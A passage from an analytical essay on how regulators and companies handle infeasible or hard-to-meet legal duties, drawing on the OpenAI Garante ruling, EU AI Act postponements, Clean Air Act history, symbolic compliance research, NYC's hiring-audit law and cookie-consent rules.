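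The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. It examined only jurisdiction, the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak. The Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it kept its power over breaches that had ended before that date, and it passed the continuing ones to Ireland. The court rejected this argument, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. It also objected that the Garante's distinction would force judges to examine the merits of a breach to determine who could rule on it. The court did not decide whether OpenAI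 had broken the law, and it did not base its ruling on feasibility.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to consider the merits. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique by members of the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, doubts that it can. Ireland's jurisdiction over OpenAI comes from the company's establishment there, and the launch-period conduct ended before that establishment existed. If the critics are right, the judgment took the case away from Italy without giving it to another authority. No appeal by the Garante and no Irish decision on the allegations had come to light by early December 2026.

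The judgment also lets companies escape fines by opening an office at the right moment. Critics give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel. If it set up a recognised European office a month before one of them issued a fine, that fine and every other pending one would be invalid under the Rome court's reasoning. The Garante restricted DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data at the start of 2025, when the app had gained millions of downloads within days, according to Garante Privacy (2026). The ban was still in place in March 2026, and the Cross-Border Data Forum attributes it to the company's failure to engage with GDPR requirements. OpenAI negotiated with the Garante and was back in Italy within weeks. The different outcomes suggest that, at least in Italy, cooperation mattered more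 than the ability to make a chatbot accurate, since no developer could guarantee accuracy.

The Italian fine against OpenAI was mostly for breaches of feasible duties, so it does not show an infeasible law forcing authorities into selective enforcement. It can look that way because other companies also trained models on personal data from the web, yet only OpenAI was fined for its launch. The Garante has continued to enforce feasible duties. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists shortcomings in its privacy information, a late impact assessment, the late appointment of an EU representative and weak protection for minors. The Garante seems to be bringing the kind of case that can change behaviour, whether or not it planned to.

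The other European authorities had the same power at first, but none of them published a final decision on the launch. Several passed their files to Ireland after February 2024. They did not act on either feasible or infeasible duties, which suggests that jurisdiction and capacity were the main causes. Long delays also occur in cases that don't involve chatbots. In September 2026, Google was fined more than €400 million after complaints dating back to 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026).

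Four Canadian regulators investigated ChatGPT together and, in May 2026, published a 128-page report concluding that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy laws when it developed and launched the service. The report covers seven issues, including accuracy, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026). The difficulty of making a chatbot accurate evidently did not stop the regulators from reaching a conclusion. However, they took about three years, and publishing findings is easier than imposing a fine that survives an appeal.

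Luxembourg's experience with Amazon shows how demanding that can be. Its authority fined the company €746 million in 2021 for targeted advertising without proper consent. In March 2026, days before the Rome judgment, an administrative court annulled the fine. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but held that the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The authority may now reconsider the case. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that authorities can fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach. This matters for infeasible duties because OpenAI could argue that an error nobody knows how to prevent is neither. An authority could answer that the company knew of the problem and kept offering the service anyway. No court has yet settled that argument for chatbots, and an authority that can bring only a few cases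 might well choose to pursue a missing privacy notice instead.

### Holding back: settlements and good faith

The Irish data protection authority has already handled a complaint about a request that OpenAI said it could not fully answer. In June 2023 someone asked the company for a copy of all their personal data used to train its models, and later complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to Ireland. OpenAI supplied the personal data it held on the person, but they were still dissatisfied. OpenAI then explained that its training data are not indexed by person, and that it could search for an identifier such as an email address but would miss other mentions. It found no instance of the complainant's email address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training.

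Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the complainant to say by a set date if they were still unhappy. It heard nothing and closed the case in May 2025, almost two years after the original request. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes the complaint as resolved "in its entirety". The Commission never had to rule on whether the law requires more than an email search. If it had ruled for the complainant, OpenAI might have been in breach on every similar request. If it had ruled for OpenAI, other developers would have learned how much searching is enough.

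The case also complicates noyb's argument that access is feasible even where correction is not. OpenAI can search its training data for a given identifier, so it can partly answer an access request. Finding every mention of a person with a common name in a huge body of unsorted text is much harder. Answering access requests for training data completely may therefore be as infeasible as complete erasure, although OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion.

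Most Irish supervision of AI takes place outside complaints and formal inquiries. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss new products with officials before launch. According to the commission's summary (2026), it dealt with about 180 AI products and services this way between 2021 and 2025, and most of those engagements ended in recommendations. The commission credits the process with significant improvements in transparency and the protection of children. This is its own assessment, and outsiders have little evidence to check it against.

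Some settlements clearly changed what companies did. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. The pause lasted nearly a year, during which the Irish authority obtained an opinion from the European Data Protection Board on how the GDPR applies to AI models. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and technical measures that removed identifying details from training data and filtered the model's output. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop that processing permanently, and the case ended in September. Neither company paid a fine, but the authority still had its formal powers, and X settled only once it was in court.

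The most recent example dates from 4 December 2026. Several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read after a user connected an email or messaging account. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) reports that the companies have committed not to do so. The people writing to those users would probably never have known that their messages were being used. The talks took weeks. A formal case might have taken years, and the messages would already have been in the models by then.

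All these settlements concerned something a company could choose not to do. Meta could wait, X could leave European posts out of its training data, and the makers of agents could do without private messages. No European authority has obtained a similar promise that a chatbot will stop inventing facts about people, because no company could keep it. Authorities were therefore lenient with the companies in these cases without tolerating the conduct, whereas leniency over inaccurate output has largely meant tolerating it.

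However, when authorities settle without a fine, a company that proposes an intrusive use of data and drops it after an objection loses little more than the plan. It therefore has a reason to propose the intrusive version first. A regulator can counter this by occasionally bringing a formal case. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X over sexualised images that Grok appeared to have made of real people, including children.

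The EU's AI Office said in advance that it would be lenient with developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose models. The code was published on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before the duties it covers began to apply on 2 August. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that signatories may need time, for example to put cybersecurity measures in place. If they do not meet every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office will consider them to "act in good faith" and will help them catch up. Developers that do not sign must show compliance another way and explain how their measures compare with the code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

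This resembles Kleiman's advice, since the AI Office has told developers where it expects to direct most of its attention and how they can avoid that attention. Developers can also fix the tolerated shortfall, because better cybersecurity takes months of work but no scientific breakthrough. The statement sets no end date for the presumption of good faith. But the AI Act did not allow the Commission to fine these developers until August 2026, so the office gave up little in the first year. A company that signed in 2025 and still has not carried out its commitments now has much less reason to expect patience.

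### Postponing and softening the rules

Legislators can also spare authorities this problem by changing the law. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

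According to Recital 40 of the amendment, the duties were delayed because technical standards and other guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. The missing standards include harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Once the Commission has officially referenced them, anyone who follows them is presumed to comply. Applying the duties on the original date would have risked a significant increase in costs, according to the recital.

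A duty can be feasible even when standards are missing. Companies may assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, with or without a harmonised standard. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, however, makers of some biometric systems may rely on self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, an outside body designated by a public authority must assess the system. A maker with no standard to follow and no designated body available would have no lawful way to sell its system. This is a clear case of institutional infeasibility, but it affected only part of what the amendment postponed.

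Postponing a duty can leave firms that prepared on time worse off than those that waited. Suppose a company must decide a year before a deadline whether to prepare. In this invented example, preparing now costs €2 million and rushing at the last minute costs €3 million. But if the legislature postpones the duty and the standards arrive in the meantime, a company that prepared early must spend another €1 million adapting its work, while one that waited can do it properly the first time for €2 million. The wrong choice costs an extra €1 million in either case, so the company should wait if it thinks postponement is more likely than not. Each postponement gives firms more reason to expect another. If enough of them wait, the whole industry will be unprepared as the new date approaches, and legislators will hear that enforcing the law would be impractical.

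The AI Act also rewards delay. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Postponing the date for stand-alone systems gave companies 16 more months to launch products under this exemption.

Supporters of the postponement can reply that enforcing the duties without standards would have been arbitrary. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Without a standard, officials in 27 countries would have had to decide what level is appropriate for a hiring tool or a credit model, and a company might have met the requirement in one country and failed it in another. Some governments had not set up the authority that was supposed to decide. A company could have been fined because an official disagreed with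 its reasonable reading of the requirement. Fuller would probably have counted that as a failure to govern by rules at all.

This reply is persuasive for open-ended requirements, but less so for simple ones. A company doesn't need a harmonised standard to know that its system keeps no logs or that nobody is overseeing it. The EU could have started with those duties and postponed the rest. It could also have tied the start date to the arrival of the standards, but it chose fixed dates, though the recital asks the Commission to have guidance and other support ready in time. If the standards are late again, the argument for another postponement will be as strong in 2027 as it was in 2026.

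The amendment kept the duties on general-purpose models and banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office stronger powers, including continuing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company selling recruitment software might reasonably have concluded that the EU had stopped enforcing AI law, but a developer of a large model would have had little reason to think so.

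The same amendment softened a duty that had applied since February 2025. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent," a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The legislators explain in the recital that strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and created an extra burden, especially for smaller ones.

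The original AI literacy duty was feasible because it required companies to ensure literacy only "to their best extent". A company whose employees learned little from a good training course had probably complied. The change removed a doubt about how much learning a company had to achieve, but it also made the duty easier to satisfy on paper, since almost any course supports the development of literacy to some degree. Legislators can evidently weaken a rule because it is burdensome or vague even when companies are able to meet it, so the softening of a rule is, by itself, poor evidence that the original was infeasible.

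Other governments have also delayed their AI laws or the penalties in them. In August 2025, Colorado's legislature moved the start of its 2024 law on high-risk AI systems from February to June 2026, before any company had to comply. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and that period is still running. This gives companies time to adjust while the duties already apply, and lets officials learn from the first breaches before they punish anyone. But companies also know they can ignore the law for a year without being fined.

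### When a strict mandate produces fewer rules

American scholars noticed in the 1980s that an extreme mandate can lead an agency to regulate less. John Mendeloff's *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988) examines the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which limits workers' exposure to dangerous substances. It argues that the agency regulated a few substances too strictly and, partly for that reason, left many others almost unregulated. Very strict limits are expensive for industry, so companies fight them in court, and the agency needs years of evidence to defend each one.

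Suppose an agency has ten years to regulate a list of equally harmful substances. It could write three strict rules that each remove 95% of the harm from one substance, or twelve moderate rules that each remove 60%. The strict rules would remove harm equivalent to that of 2.85 substances, and the moderate rules 7.2. These figures are illustrative, and the result depends on how much faster the agency can write moderate rules. Mendeloff thought the difference was large enough to justify standards that were less strict but covered more substances.

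The legal scholar John Dwyer made a similar argument about air pollution in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990). In 1970 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants and limit them enough to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". For many carcinogens, scientists could not identify any completely safe level of exposure, so the law, read literally, seemed to require zero emissions, which would have closed whole industries. Dwyer called such legislation symbolic because Congress could take credit for promising complete safety while leaving the agency to deal with the consequences. The EPA mainly responded by avoiding listing pollutants, since listing one triggered the duty to regulate it. By 1990 it had listed only eight and set standards for seven.

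The strict mandate seems to be a large part of the reason the EPA set so few limits on toxic substances. The agency also had limited staff, uncertain science and, in the early 1980s, leaders who were hostile to new regulation. But it faced the same constraints when it set limits for new factories and power plants under another part of the Clean Air Act, which allowed it to consider cost and available technology. It issued dozens of those standards over the same two decades. The comparison is imperfect, because the health effects of a toxic substance can be harder to establish than the performance of a filter.

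A federal appeals court made the mandate less extreme in 1987. It held that the EPA could not consider cost when deciding what level of emissions was safe, but that "safe" did not mean free of all risk. The agency could then consider cost and technology when setting the additional margin of safety. The EPA had spent much of the time before the ruling avoiding a duty that may never have been as impossible as it had feared.

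In 1990 Congress replaced the system. It listed 189 pollutants itself and told the EPA to base its first round of standards on what the best-performing plants already achieved. The agency then issued standards for well over a hundred types of industrial plant. Mendeloff and Dwyer would have predicted this, but Congress had also taken away the EPA's choice over which pollutants to list and had set deadlines that others could enforce in court. Either the deadlines or the more achievable standards could explain the change, so the record after 1990 cannot show whether weak enforcement or infeasibility had been the problem. The comparison between different parts of the Clean Air Act before 1990 is better evidence.

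The EPA could avoid an unworkable duty by leaving a pollutant off a public list, and anyone could count the omissions. Data-protection authorities have no such list. If an infeasible duty makes them reluctant to act, they will leave investigations unopened or unfinished, which looks much the same as the effect of a staff shortage.

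## How do companies respond to duties they cannot meet?

A company that cannot meet a duty can work towards the target knowing it will fall short, comply only symbolically, certify something false, rearrange its affairs so that the rule no longer applies, or leave the market. Companies also respond to feasible duties in all of these ways.

### Five responses

OpenAI made a real effort when it connected ChatGPT to web search, even though it still could not guarantee accurate answers about people.

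Symbolic compliance is harder to spot from outside. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI, gives an example from a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to justify the model. Some of these measures conflict mathematically, so a model that does badly on one may well do better on another, and a company that runs enough of them has a good chance of finding a favorable result.

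The clearest example of false certification in data privacy involves a duty that was easy to meet. TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals to websites, told the public that it rechecked every certified site each year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The company settled for $200,000.

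Facebook is an example of legal redesign. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply, it confirmed it would move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent. Facebook said it would offer the same privacy controls everywhere, but those users could no longer complain to the Irish data protection authority.

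Doreen McBarnet, a British sociologist of law, uses the term "creative compliance" for following the letter of a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. With Christopher Whelan, she studied British companies that kept debt out of their accounts. Group accounts had to include the debts of every subsidiary, but company law defined "subsidiary" precisely, so lawyers designed companies that fell just outside the definition to hold the debt. Precise rules are especially easy to avoid this way because companies can see exactly where the duty stops. California's SB 53, for instance, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that kept its training to 9 × 10²⁵ would fall outside the law however dangerous its model was.

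A company may stop using a tool only where the law applies. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring algorithms, one employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. It could have met the law's requirements but evidently decided that the tools were not worth the trouble there.

### How paperwork comes to count as compliance

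The sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) gives the best-known account of how symbolic compliance arises. It examines how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left open what employers had to do to comply.

Employers asked personnel managers and lawyers for advice, and they recommended measures that a company could show to outsiders, such as a written policy, an equal-opportunity office and a grievance procedure. Other companies copied these structures, until an employer without them looked careless. Managers ran the structures according to their own priorities, and might treat a discrimination complaint as a personality clash. When an employee sued, the employer pointed to its policy and grievance procedure, and judges increasingly accepted their existence as evidence that it had not discriminated. Edelman called this "legal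 endogeneity", because the organisations that a law regulates end up shaping what the law means.

The last step has some statistical support. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* (2011) that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies became symbols of compliance first inside organisations and later in the courts. In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman analysed a representative sample of federal judgments from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on the presence of such policies and procedures without examining whether they worked.

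That correlation does not show that the judges were wrong. Employers with grievance procedures may discriminate less, and a judge who already favours the employer may cite the policy as an extra reason. Robin Stryker, in *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), also notes that managers' reinterpretation of the law does not always harm equality at work. In *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), Catherine Albiston asks when symbolic structures might be effective. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly gave a partial answer in 2006, using three decades of data on about 700 American workplaces. Employers that made particular people responsible for diversity later promoted more women and Black employees into management, whereas diversity training did little. This suggests that a structure can change practice if someone in it is responsible for results.

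Edelman's account depends on a duty being vague, not infeasible. An employer can refrain from discriminating even if it isn't sure what a court will count as discrimination. An infeasible duty could lead to the same outcome for a different reason. If no company can deliver the required result, each can only show how hard it tried, and a regulator may have little else to distinguish companies by.

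The most profitable response to an infeasible duty depends on what the regulator checks. Suppose a developer faces a 10% yearly chance of a €20 million fine for its chatbot's inaccurate output. Real improvements would cost €1 million a year, and an impressive compliance file would cost €300,000. If the regulator judges companies by their files, a good file might cut the chance of a fine to 4%, saving €1.2 million in expected fines, while improvements would save nothing. If the regulator instead tests the chatbot and gives credit for fewer errors, improvements might cut the chance to 2%, saving €1.6 million, and the money spent on the file would be wasted.

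European law may already make compliance records more useful to companies. A GDPR fine requires intent or negligence, and years of impact assessments and training records help a company argue that it was not negligent. Some of those records will reflect real care, but an authority that reads only the records will struggle to tell which ones.

Ari Ezra Waldman, an American law professor, applied Edelman's account to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Requirements such as "privacy by design" leave companies to work out what to do. According to Waldman, privacy officers, lawyers and software vendors respond with training, audits and paper trails, which people mistake for obeying the law. The cookie banner is probably the most familiar product of this kind of compliance. Waldman's book *Industry Unbound* (2021), based on fieldwork in the technology industry, describes companies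 that steered even committed privacy staff towards work that rarely interfered with data collection.

Facebook's experience with the FTC fits Waldman's argument. Under a 2012 settlement, Facebook had to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively over the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained its users' data through an app. Facebook could have prevented this by giving apps less access, so infeasibility did not cause the failure. Despite the favourable assessment, the FTC investigated once the scandal became public, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the settlement.

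### Certifying the impossible

The closest direct evidence on impossible demands comes from the US Army. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a 2002 Army War College study that added up all the training required of company commanders, who typically lead 100 to 200 soldiers. This training would have taken 297 days, but commanders had only 256 days for it. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where Army companies could finish all the mandatory tasks in the cycle that prepared them for deployment.

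Wong and Gerras, two retired officers who worked at the War College, wanted to know how units reconciled this with reports of full compliance. They talked with scores of officers and some civilians, including captains at two bases, majors at a third, staff officers at the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many began by insisting that they had never submitted a false report. After about 20 minutes, phrases like "checking the box" came up, and then people admitted to false reporting more freely.

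One captain described squads of nine that picked their smartest member to take an online course nine times, so that every soldier had a certificate. Another captain's unit had to provide quarterly training on preventing sexual assault. It gathered the platoons around the radio, told them not to touch girls, and counted that as the training.

According to Wong and Gerras, officers could seldom report that they had not finished. An honest commander who reported 85% would look worse than colleagues who all claimed 100%. Headquarters staff were not really deceived. Several Pentagon officers said they did not trust the compliance data, and one had sent in inaccurate data himself when he served in a unit. The false reports let both sides continue as before. Over time, officers stopped thinking of a signature on a form as a moral matter, a process psychologists call "ethical fading". They also told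 themselves they were protecting their soldiers from pointless work.

This is good evidence of how false certification happens, but weaker evidence of how often it happens. Wong and Gerras did not count how many officers had lied, and they had no comparison group of units with a manageable workload. The 297-day figure was also 13 years old when their report came out. Officers also invented dates for quarterly counselling sessions with their subordinates, which any officer could surely have held. They may have become used to lying about impossible requirements and then lied about possible ones too, or they may simply have lied wherever nobody checked.

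The officers did not lie about everything. One said that people reported promptly and accurately when they understood why a report was needed, as with a request to evacuate casualties. But officers disagreed about which reports mattered. Some thought they could keep quiet about a weapon fired by accident if they dealt with it themselves, while others thought it was a serious breach that a leader had to report. If an overloaded organisation lets individuals decide which rules to neglect, it cannot be sure that they will neglect only the trivial ones.

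A compliance manager at an AI company may similarly face many forms, each manageable alone. But the company has more options than an army officer. It can lobby to change the rule, challenge it in court or stop offering the product. It may also have more to lose from lying, since some laws, such as SB 53, penalise false statements separately.

An older experiment had the comparison group that the Army study lacked. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 students seven rounds of a word game. In each round, the students had one minute to make as many words as they could from seven new letters. The researchers told one group to do its best. They gave two other groups a goal of nine words a round, which only about the top tenth had reached in a pilot test, and promised students in one of those groups $2 for each round in which they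 met it.

The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and recorded whether they had made at least nine valid words in each round. Those in the paid group took their own winnings from an envelope of cash. Everyone put their workbook and answer sheet in separate sealed boxes, which made the two appear impossible to match. The researchers could still match them without learning anyone's name, because each student's last set of letters was unique and appeared on both documents.

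Students with a goal falsely claimed success in an average of 11% of the rounds in which they had missed it, compared with 3% for students told to do their best. Among those with a goal, the rate was 13% when money was at stake and 8% when it was not, so a goal encouraged lying even without a reward. Students with a goal performed only slightly better, making 5.8 to 6.2 valid words a round compared with 5.5 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

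Even when there seemed to be no risk of being caught, students with a goal admitted most of their failures. The goal was also difficult but not impossible. Schweitzer and colleagues found that the link between goals and lying was particularly strong among students who had only just missed the goal. If companies behave similarly, a duty slightly out of reach may tempt them to lie more than one that nobody would believe they had met. However, a word game is weak evidence of how companies behave, and a company's statement usually passes through several people, any of whom might object.

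Hard goals have also worked in other settings. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies, most of them on the benefits of specific, challenging goals, and found that such goals generally improve performance. In a later exchange with them, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues compared goal setting to a potent medication that has both benefits and systematic harms. A very demanding legal duty might likewise produce both better technology and more false reports.

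### A feasible duty that few employers visibly met

New York City's Local Law 144 helps separate infeasibility from other causes of noncompliance, because employers could comply with it. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

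The audit's main calculation is simple. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, women have an impact ratio of 30/40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a possible problem. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that streamlines compliance. They had difficulties with data, and they work for an auditing company, which gives them an interest in presenting the task as manageable, but the duty was clearly one that companies could meet.

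Few employers visibly complied. In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

But the missing audits do not prove that hundreds of employers broke the law. Some used no automated tool. Others may have sent notices only to people who applied, which the students did not do. The law also covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or substantially assists it. A tool meets this test under the city's rules if, for example, its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties, depending on how they described their hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey,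 23 said that the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or is exempt from it, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Employers also had a reason not to publish a poor impact ratio, which could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. The city's fine could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a lawsuit could cost far more, and an employer might reasonably judge the fine unlikely. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that figure. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

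Enforcement was unlikely because the department relied on complaints, and applicants had little chance of knowing that a tool had assessed them or that a required audit was missing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

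Some of the employers that did publish seem to have treated it as a formality. The 18 reports included only 13 different documents, because several employers had posted the same report as their software vendor. One employer began its audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that Local Law 144 did not cover its tool. None of the reports explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. An employer could publish a ratio showing serious bias, change nothing and still comply with Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would continue to apply.

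Box-ticking can arise without infeasibility, as it did in New York through weak enforcement, a loosely defined scope and the fear of creating evidence for a lawsuit. The case does not show which of the three mattered most, or whether an infeasible duty would have made things worse. More evidence may come from the city, where the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. If many more audits appear as a result, weak enforcement was probably a large part of the problem. If employers mostly redefine how they use their tools instead, the law's scope would seem to be the bigger problem.

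### Documentation and capacity inside AI companies

The New York study covered employers that mostly bought their software from others. Deng and colleagues reviewed research, published up to August 2025, on the people who develop such software. Most of the studies used interviews or surveys about "responsible AI", meaning work on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety.

Documentation has improved. Between 2018 and 2022, many studies found that companies kept patchy records of this work or none at all. More recent studies describe designated staff who record how a model performs, what harms it might cause and what users report after its release. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. Documentation is more than symbolic when it helps a team find and fix faults, but some practitioners worried that it was becoming a compliance exercise.

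Companies usually blamed box-ticking on a lack of time and staff. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies gave responsible-AI work less priority than other AI development. Teams had to fit their tests into launch schedules set by others, so they sometimes checked only superficially for bias even though they knew how to do a deeper analysis. Start-ups had even fewer resources. A test that a company could run with another month and two more engineers is feasible, so much of the box-ticking seems to come from companies' own priorities.

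Many practitioners also did not understand the differences between common fairness measures, and many found regulations too abstract or too ambitious to put into practice. It is hard to tell from such complaints whether a duty is infeasible or the company has not hired anyone who knows how to meet it. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators require or encourage companies to build capacity, for example through dedicated roles, training and clear ways to escalate concerns. They warn that without it, compliance may amount to symbolic documentation.

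The review is a limited guide to today's leading AI developers. Most of the studies it covers concern older kinds of machine learning, few examine companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and only two used controlled experiments. People who work on responsible AI also have a reason to say their teams need more money, although they are in a good position to know whether this is true.

The same studies suggest that a law can change companies before anyone enforces it. Practitioners used existing rules, such as the GDPR, and forthcoming ones, such as the AI Act, to persuade managers to pay for their work. Companies that expected regulation wrote internal policies, created specialist roles and set up review processes. Some of this was surely for show, but it also gave staff the time and authority to do work that managers had treated as optional. If companies invested because they expected a deadline,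 the EU's postponement of its rules on high-risk systems may have weakened the case for investing at companies that had not yet started.

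## Did cookie-consent rules fail because they were infeasible or because they were not enforced?

Cookie consent provides a much larger test than New York's hiring law, because researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of European websites. The rules include several duties that any site can meet and one that part of the advertising industry may be unable to meet. If infeasibility is the main cause of non-compliance, websites should usually meet the easy duties and often fail the hard one.

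### What a website has to do

The ePrivacy Directive requires websites to get consent for non-essential cookies. Under the GDPR, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. In practice, a website has to let visitors refuse as easily as they accept, hold back its trackers until they choose, and respect a refusal.

None of this needs new technology. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that some details are unsettled. The French authority treats closing a banner as a refusal and the Swedish one does not, and the Danish authority objects to using green to steer people's choice. But a site can avoid most of these doubts with two plain buttons of the same size and colour.

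The main cost of complying is lost advertising income. In an earlier experiment that Nouwens and colleagues cite, removing the reject button from the first screen raised acceptance from 55% to 77%. Three other studies found increases of 13, 19 and about 30 percentage points. At the rates in the first experiment, a site that put the button back could lose more than a quarter of the visitors it is allowed to track. So c, the cost of compliance in the deterrence condition, can be large even when the change takes little programming.

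Many companies installed cookie banners around the time the GDPR began to apply in 2018. Their legal duties on cookies had hardly changed, but the penalties had, and Nouwens and colleagues attribute the rush to panic about fines. Authorities then did little about online tracking for several years. Most studies from 2020 found a reject button on fewer than 10% of banners, so the fear of fines had led companies to add banners without giving visitors much choice.

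### Can an advertising auction obtain valid consent?

The duty that is hard to meet is obtaining informed consent for real-time bidding, the automated auctions that sell advertising space while a page loads. The website sends out a bid request describing the page and the visitor. Many companies receive it, look up what they or data brokers know about that person, and decide what to offer. The winner shows its advertisement, but the losing bidders have also received the data.

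IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising, created the Transparency and Consent Framework to give these auctions a legal basis. The framework records a visitor's choices in a code called a TC string, which is sent with the bid request so that recipients can see what the visitor has allowed. In February 2022 the Belgian data-protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered it to bring the framework into line with the GDPR. Veale, Nouwens and Teixeira Santos (2022), in *Impossible Asks*, argue that IAB Europe could not comply with that order unless the auctions changed.

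Informed consent requires the visitor to know what will happen to their data. Bidders and brokers add to a bid request whatever seems profitable at the time, so nobody can say in advance which kinds of data they will combine. Any consent notice must therefore be so broad that visitors learn little from it.

The number of companies receiving data made it harder to inform users. IAB Europe's register of approved companies listed 790 in February 2022, and reading their descriptions in a typical banner would have taken an average adult more than half an hour. The Belgian authority considered that disproportionate, but it also wanted more specific information about each company. IAB Europe could hardly make the notice both more detailed and short enough to read.

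Withdrawing consent may be even harder. Companies in the auction recognise people by matching cookies and other identifiers. To tell all of them that a visitor has changed their mind, the system would have to identify that visitor throughout the network, which is the kind of tracking the visitor wants to stop. If IAB Europe expels a company for misusing data, the company disappears from the banner, and visitors can no longer withdraw their consent there.

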